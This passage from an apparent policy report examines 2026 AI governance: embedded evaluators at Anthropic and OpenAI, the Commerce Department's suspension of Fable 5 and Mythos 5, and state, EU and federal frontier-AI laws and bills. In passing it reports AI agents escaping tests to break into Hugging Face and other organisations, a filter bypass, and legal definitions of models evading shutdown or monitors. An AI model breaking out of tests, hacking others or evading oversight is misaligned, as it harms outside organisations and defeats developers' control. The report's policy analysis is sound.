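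To make this credible, more than 100 researchers and practitioners asked for evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company, in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which acknowledges that no standards exist yet for access, reporting or funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work. This arrangement seems hard to reconcile with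 the letter's conditions.

The main dispute came to be over evaluators' right to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. As late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking strict control over publication, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI disputed this, saying it wanted only to redact confidential information, and Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions.

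Ten days later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can object publicly to any redaction. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* also describes a lower tier of evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, who still need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it requires approval while new evaluators learn how its models work, but the requirement falls short of what Amodei promised.

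OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. The published terms vary a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff have access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve |
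| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months | Apollo; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests for six weeks from early December | Transluce; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
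| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff can take part and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, so readers should at least learn about the gaps in its access.

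Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance, which could discourage employees from reporting something awkward. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

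OpenAI had also fired three safety employees, one of whom had been its technical contact for outsiders investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from Altman's promise, though this does not establish why it fired them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose capable groups. But he notes that the company linked the programme to the White House accord, which requires only an outside assessment of its controls, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

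Outside investigators are also short of time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, and six in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. METR's work at Anthropic could become continuous, but a six-week pilot is too short to show whether controls weaken after the visitors leave.

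None of these arrangements lets an evaluator stop a release. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can go to the company's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted report. A damning public report might drive away customers or prompt a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in mid-November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. Such penalties depend on a court or the public acting on what the evaluator was able to publish.

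Evaluators also have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate. Transluce hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details are not yet agreed, so OpenAI will probably know what the first report contains before it decides how much Transluce can see next time. Refusing OpenAI's money does not remove that pressure. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, an operator that fell out with INPO still had NRC inspectors on site.

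## How the US government controlled releases without a statute

None of the outside evaluators working with Anthropic and OpenAI can stop a release. The US government stopped a release in June 2026, although Congress had passed no law giving it power over frontier models. Federal officials soon also had a say in who got some new models first, mostly through requests and private agreements.

### The executive order of 2 June

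In May, President Trump withdrew an order on frontier models before signing it, over concerns that it would hold back American AI companies. The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark measures a model's cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials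 to select the first outside users.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to any other trusted partner, though some accounts describe this as a review before public release. Under such an order, Anthropic could have given officials access to Mythos Preview for a month before Apple or JPMorganChase got it.

Trump also stated that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another section preserves agencies' powers under existing law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

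### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic employees working in the US, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening.

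Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable 5's filters. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

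The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The discovery of a bypass afterwards suggests that a review before release would not spare companies from sudden orders after it. The tests were not necessarily careless, since Anthropic had warned that every safeguard in the industry has some weakness.

The White House saw it differently. According to the Atlantic Council, a senior official told Politico anonymously that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate before turning to export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

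Commerce then lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 approved US organisations and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had the stronger safeguards, which makes sense if officials trusted approved users more than they trusted filters. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

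In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's account of Lutnick's letter. Mythos 5 would stay confined to approved US organisations. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)). By July, the company was working with the US government to restore international partners' access.

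### GPT-5.6 Sol and the choice of customers

On 26 June OpenAI gave a small group of partners its GPT-5.6 models, including the most capable, Sol. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" in a public post and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. He reportedly told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI had shared the list of partners with the government. It also said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to the intelligence firm Stratfor.

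On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The 12-day delay is unusually informative because OpenAI said what it would have done without the request.

Later that month, CNBC reported that officials had taken over from the companies in deciding who could join Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Constantin (2026) noted in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the White House insisted participation was voluntary. Both accounts could be true if a company may stay out of the arrangement but must accept the officials' choices once it joins.

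The evidence that officials approved every name is thin, because CNBC relied on two anonymous sources. But officials probably had real influence, given OpenAI's statement and Commerce's list of approved organisations. Since October, Anthropic's published rules have provided for joint review with the government only in its most sensitive tier of cyber access.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

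The White House said in early August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. On 13 October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no sign that the White House had published it by early December.

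According to leaked details that Axios reported and The Blaze relayed in *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the framework exempts open-source models and limits how the developer's own staff can use a new model during the 30-day review. If this is accurate, the limit on staff could matter more than the review, because the models that attacked outside organisations this summer were still being tested. The exemption is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw an open model after a mistake.

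The secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the biggest developers received a preview that open-source developers largely missed. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the rules. Until it does, the largest companies can plan for a review, but a start-up may not know whether its next model will need one.

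Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, thinks the government could publish the threshold without revealing its tests. For decades, export-control rules have stated how strong an encryption product or how fast a processor must be before the rules apply, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she worries that without published thresholds and time limits, the outcome will depend on a company's relationship with the White House.

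The government's testers have also become less open. In August Congress began asking why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on models. Two former officials told AP that the White House had since asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (AmericaTeVe's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. It would benefit from both, since it has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

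Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials reviewed it under the framework first. Mythos 5.2, also released in November, went into the existing access tiers, so the government kept its part in choosing the most sensitive users.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which first officially met on 15 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

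The task force's leaders began by warning companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. The task force commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. It has since agreed dates with the companies for carrying out the White House accord.

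Companies have reason to take the warning seriously. According to the Cato Institute, Michael has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". Ferguson's agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the people behind the task force's requests could therefore penalize a company that refuses.

### How far export-control law reaches

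The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. It can do this privately with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips going to China.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions in the letter to Anthropic, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for this concern. But Lutnick applied the rule to every foreign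 person, which the firm calls unprecedented. One customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive.

It is harder to say whether answering a prompt counts as an export. If a company gives controlled source code to a foreign engineer in Seattle, the law treats this as an export to her home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, never its code or weights. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill now before Congress would extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the current law does not cover it.

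Commerce's best argument may be distillation, in which a foreign rival could train its own model on another model's answers. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, selling access is a little like exporting the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules let a company give a foreign national in the US the compiled version of a program, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

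The courts may never settle the point, because Commerce lifted the directive a week after the lawsuit. Even if Commerce is right about the law, the power has large gaps. Commerce cannot use it to stop a company from serving American citizens and permanent residents, or to stop American staff from using a model inside the company. The directive became a total shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens or permanent residents. Export-control law also exempts software that is already widely available, so it would probably be hard to use against open weights after publication. It is therefore most useful against hosted models with customers abroad, which developers can already withdraw themselves.

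### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together do what a licensing law would do. The administration sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access and tells the company when it may release the model to everyone. No single step creates a licence, but after seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional.

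*What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), which comes from the other side of the political spectrum, also describes the system as de facto involuntary licensing. Its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

GPT-5.6 fits the description well. OpenAI wanted to release it, waited at the government's request, and launched it broadly after officials agreed. But a licensing law would have made an unapproved launch illegal, whereas OpenAI could have gone ahead on 26 June without breaking any known rule. Commerce would then have had to decide whether to send another letter on doubtful legal authority. That makes the system weaker than licensing against a company willing to fight in court. It may be stronger against one that also wants government contracts, or one that is about to sell shares and cannot risk a sudden shutdown.

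Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to one president holding such power without rules. Officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back a company's model while letting a competitor release one. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic had reason to suspect hostility, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March and the two were still in court over the label.

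He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

### Unchecked discretion and free speech

The Cato Institute shares Conner's worry about abuse but is more concerned with speech. People use AI models to write, research and argue, so Cato considers many uses of them protected by the First Amendment. An administration could call a model dangerous when its real complaint was that the answers were "too woke". Since officials do not have to meet a published threshold or give reasons, a company might struggle to prove the motive.

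Cato also objects to "jawboning", in which officials pressure a private company into doing something they have not lawfully ordered. A company that complies after a phone call may have no written order to challenge in court.

An Anthropic customer sued over the June directive, so Cato overstates the problem when it claims that companies cannot turn to the courts. But the directive was a formal order, and Anthropic's models were available again before the case had got far. For a company losing customers every day, agreeing to the government's terms may be the only remedy that works quickly enough.

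The free-speech risk depends on how much discretion officials have. If they could block a model only after it had completed a specified hacking test, they would find it hard to block one over its political content. Conner warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release. A narrow published rule would answer much of this objection, though not Cato's broader distrust of letting the government keep models off the market.

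### What the government can say in its defence

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the June order as strengthening cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure while keeping the US ahead in AI. Officials can also point out that they acted within days of learning about the bypass, whereas Congress would have needed months. Both interruptions were short, and Anthropic's left it with a duty to report malicious activity.

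Secrecy also has a reasonable purpose. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what the agency considers dangerous. These risks justify keeping the tests secret, but they don't justify withholding the list of who has seen the framework or the time limits for a review.

The government's policy changes are harder to defend. Within 18 days, it banned foreign users from both models, let selected organisations back into one, and then dropped the licence requirement. Because the negotiations were private, it is not publicly clear why Fable 5 would have been too dangerous for foreigners on 12 June but safe by 30 June.

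### Restraint under threat

AI companies may have limited their releases after the June directive out of caution, but their behavior alone can't show whether they would have done so without government pressure. Supporters of self-governance therefore can't rely on those releases as evidence that it works. OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 Sol should not count as voluntary restraint at all, given what Altman said about it.

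The continuing limits on the Mythos 5 line are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than they first seemed. Anthropic chose the original restriction, but by the end of June it had also agreed with Commerce to limit the model to approved organisations. Opening Mythos 5 to everyone in July would have risked another letter. The April decision on Mythos Preview is much better evidence, because Anthropic made it before the government had used export controls against any model.

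Some supporters might reply that the combination of company decisions and government pressure worked, because companies cooperated and dangerous capabilities stayed restricted without a new statute. That is a fair defence of informal government pressure, but it means the government was partly responsible for restrictions credited to the companies. The arrangement also depends on officials who want to restrain AI companies, and the next administration may not want to.

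People who want binding law got some of what they ask for, because somebody outside the company could stop a release and a company that refused faced real consequences. But the framework reportedly exempts open models, so it does not cover every developer. Outsiders also cannot read the rules, so they cannot check whether anyone follows them. Trump is accountable to voters, but they cannot judge decisions whose reasons he keeps secret.

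Companies that want their own practices made law can cite the summer's events as a reason for settled procedures. Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks under a process it could not predict. People who favour wide access can cite the same events as a warning about any government veto, whether or not its rules are published. The June directive cut off foreign hospitals and security teams along with foreign spies, and a licensing authority with clear rules could make the same choice.

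## What laws and bills would have changed in the Mythos decision

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into computers as well as Mythos Preview could. The developer earns well over $500 million a year and trained the model with enough computing power to meet every legal threshold. It can keep the model for its own staff, give it to about fifty chosen partners, or sell it to everyone. Anthropic had the same three options in April 2026. California's SB 53 already applied to Anthropic. The EU's AI Act also applied in principle, but the European Commission could not yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

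### The state laws

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on it that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks.

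A restricted release still requires this report. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available for a third party to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The fifty organisations searching their own software for flaws were third parties, so Anthropic had the same duty in April as if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone. It published a system card on the day of the announcement. It is less clear whether a report was due some weeks earlier, when the first partners had the model. One arguably was if they were already using it to secure their products, but not if they were mainly helping to evaluate it.

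Under California's SB 53, a developer that keeps a model for its own staff does not have to publish a report on it. The developer must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public does not get to read these summaries.

Nobody can use SB 53 to stop a release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives some legal force to a company's promises. OpenAI, for example, could face a penalty if it really did release GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. But Anthropic's framework did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview, so SB 53 would have allowed the company to sell the model to everyone on 7 April. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as long as it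 publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits Mythos Preview poorly. It covers a cyberattack, however destructive, only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal steers the model step by step may fall outside the definition, even though this was one of the main dangers Anthropic wanted to prevent.

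New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can be higher. *A View from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the state laws' fines at between $1 million and $3 million. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which leaves the release decision with the company.

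The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that wanted to release a Mythos-level model quickly could have skipped it.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties depend largely on where its customers are. The duties for a general-purpose model begin when the developer places it on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so a single German software company among the fifty partners would be enough. A developer that chose only American organisations might stay outside most of the Act.

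It is debatable which side of this line Mythos Preview fell on in April, because European banks had no access but launch partners such as Apple and Microsoft have large European operations. Perversely, a company that leaves Europeans off its access list may also escape the duty to assess risks to Europe, even though a stolen copy of the model would work just as well against European hospitals as against American ones.

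If the Act applies, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold. The notice may be due before training ends, so officials may hear about a model before anyone outside the company has used it.

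The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, so in April it could not have fined Anthropic for a careless general release or ordered it to withdraw the model. A developer that made such a release today would risk a withdrawal order and a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

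The Act is least settled on purely internal use. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, which explain the Act but create no duties themselves, says the rules for models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The same recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so both a developer claiming this exemption and the Commission disputing it could cite the recital.

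### Models that nobody outside has received

The summer's break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, so they show how much the rules on unreleased models matter.

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) notes that the California and New York laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without such harm, but under California's SB 53 the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may therefore not count.

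The federal FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The version introduced in July, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident on its own, and the exception for tests appears only in the separate clause on deception. Another federal bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require some developers to report incidents to the commerce secretary.

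Reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day, while a 15-day deadline would have given it until 4 August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into organisations as early as April. A deadline could have made more difference there, but only if Anthropic had known about the break-ins for some time.

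### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to cut off users, slow a system or shut it down, and would let the homeland security secretary order them to do so. The sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face as an example of the danger when they announced the bill.

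The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) may not cover that attack, because a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents began the attack during a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* describes the same problem. The bill may have this gap because it was drafted before the attack was public. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

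The government could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply once a model escapes the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live systems were not part of one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company resisting an order would rely on that phrase. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

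Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a second obstacle: the bill covers systems a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model in question. The revenue test could also exclude a new model. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year from "such technology", meaning a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. If this refers to one particular model, a new model could never qualify, because it earned nothing the year before. If it refers to all of a company's large models together, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably qualify. The secretary could settle the question, since the bill requires new rules on its definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

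Even on the broad reading, the bill would not have affected the April decision. Under its text, the secretary can give an order only after finding that a covered incident has occurred, so believing that a planned release was reckless would not be enough. Besides loss of control, these incidents include a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding what it is doing from a monitoring system, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct that its developer or operator did not intend. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as applying to any system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

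The emergency power is strong once an incident has happened. A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is treated as denied and the company can go to federal court. The secretary must also explain each order to Congress. These procedures are clearer than those Anthropic had when the Commerce Department used export controls against it in June. However, the discovery that prompted that order, a way around Fable 5's filters, would probably not have counted as a covered incident.

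### Three bills that would let officials block a model

Three other federal proposals would let officials act before a disaster. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who tests the models and how early.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to review by private verification organisations. A new under secretary of commerce would license those organisations and set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and would have 180 days to make the main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section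 by Section* (2026).

Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues write that this version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is hard to predict when the government would use its power to block a model. A verifier that examined Mythos Preview could have confirmed that the model was very good at hacking and that Anthropic was following its framework. Officials would still have had to decide how much hacking ability was too much for a general release.

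The MONITOR Act, a licensing bill, would bar developers from releasing any advanced model without official approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Its effect on the hypothetical developer would depend on what counts as a release. If giving the model to fifty partners counts, officials would have to approve a program like Project Glasswing before it began. If it does not, a developer could keep adding partners, as Anthropic did when it went from about 50 to about 200, and ask for approval only when it wanted to sell to the public.

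The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, all representatives, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

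Under such a law, government evaluators would have tested Mythos Preview before 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using it. Officials would have known about its abilities at least six weeks before the public, without depending on the company to brief them. It is less certain that the law would have prevented the summer's break-ins, because those happened during tests, and evaluators have to run tests too.

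The draft SAFE AI Act also covers more than individual releases. It would let CAISI, the federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources the company uses to develop them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

### The three options compared

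| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Internal use only | About fifty partners | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Risk summaries go to the state | Public report; no approval needed | Same as for partners |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |
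| EU AI Act | Law; Commission can enforce model rules since August 2026 | Unsettled | Full duties if the developer supplies anyone in the EU; Commission can order withdrawal | Full duties if the release includes the EU; Commission can order withdrawal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Probably not covered | Shutdown order possible after a serious incident | Same as for partners |
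| FRONTIER Act, revised | Revision of a House bill | Incident reports, if the July definition survives | Outside review; government could block a dangerous model | Same as for partners |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Licence covers release | Licence needed if this counts as release | Licence needed |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government tests the model first | Government tests; commerce secretary could block | Government tests; commerce secretary could block |

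In April 2026, no law on frontier models could have stopped a general release of Mythos Preview. The three proposals with blocking powers would have changed that, but neither they nor the pause power that Just Security recommends would have changed Anthropic's actual decision. These powers would first have made a difference with Fable 5.

The enacted laws also don't stop a company from restricting a model too tightly. Doing so breaks no rule in SB 53 or the AI Act, even if a hospital or a software maintainer needs the model to defend itself.

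### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, that would require all the Democrats plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

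The few Republican sponsors are therefore especially important. Maloy is a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act and Moran of the AI Kill Switch Act, but Schiff's bill has no Republican sponsor, and Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act by early December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government.

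Bills that have not passed by 3 January expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors have to start again. Lieu hopes to pass the AI Kill Switch Act, which is short and bipartisan, before then. If he runs out of time, he will be well placed to revive it, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post in November. Democrats also have to agree on which committees handle AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own.

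The bills have changed most in how they treat state law. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden for three years state rules on how companies build models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), this could have displaced all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

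If the invented developer were a start-up with revenue of $30 million instead of more than $500 million, SB 53 would still require it to publish a basic report when it deployed a frontier model. FPF points out that the June draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, so this one would have had no federal duty, and possibly no state duty either. The three latest proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place, though Trahan's outline would override weaker ones.

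More ambitious ideas are further from becoming law. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework for chartering AI companies but has not yet introduced it as a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety requirements, and to ban "superintelligence" permanently. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for decades. Sanders plans to revive his bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

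States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. The prospect of federal preemption might once have discouraged states from acting, but preemption is now less likely.

### Whether a law would come too late

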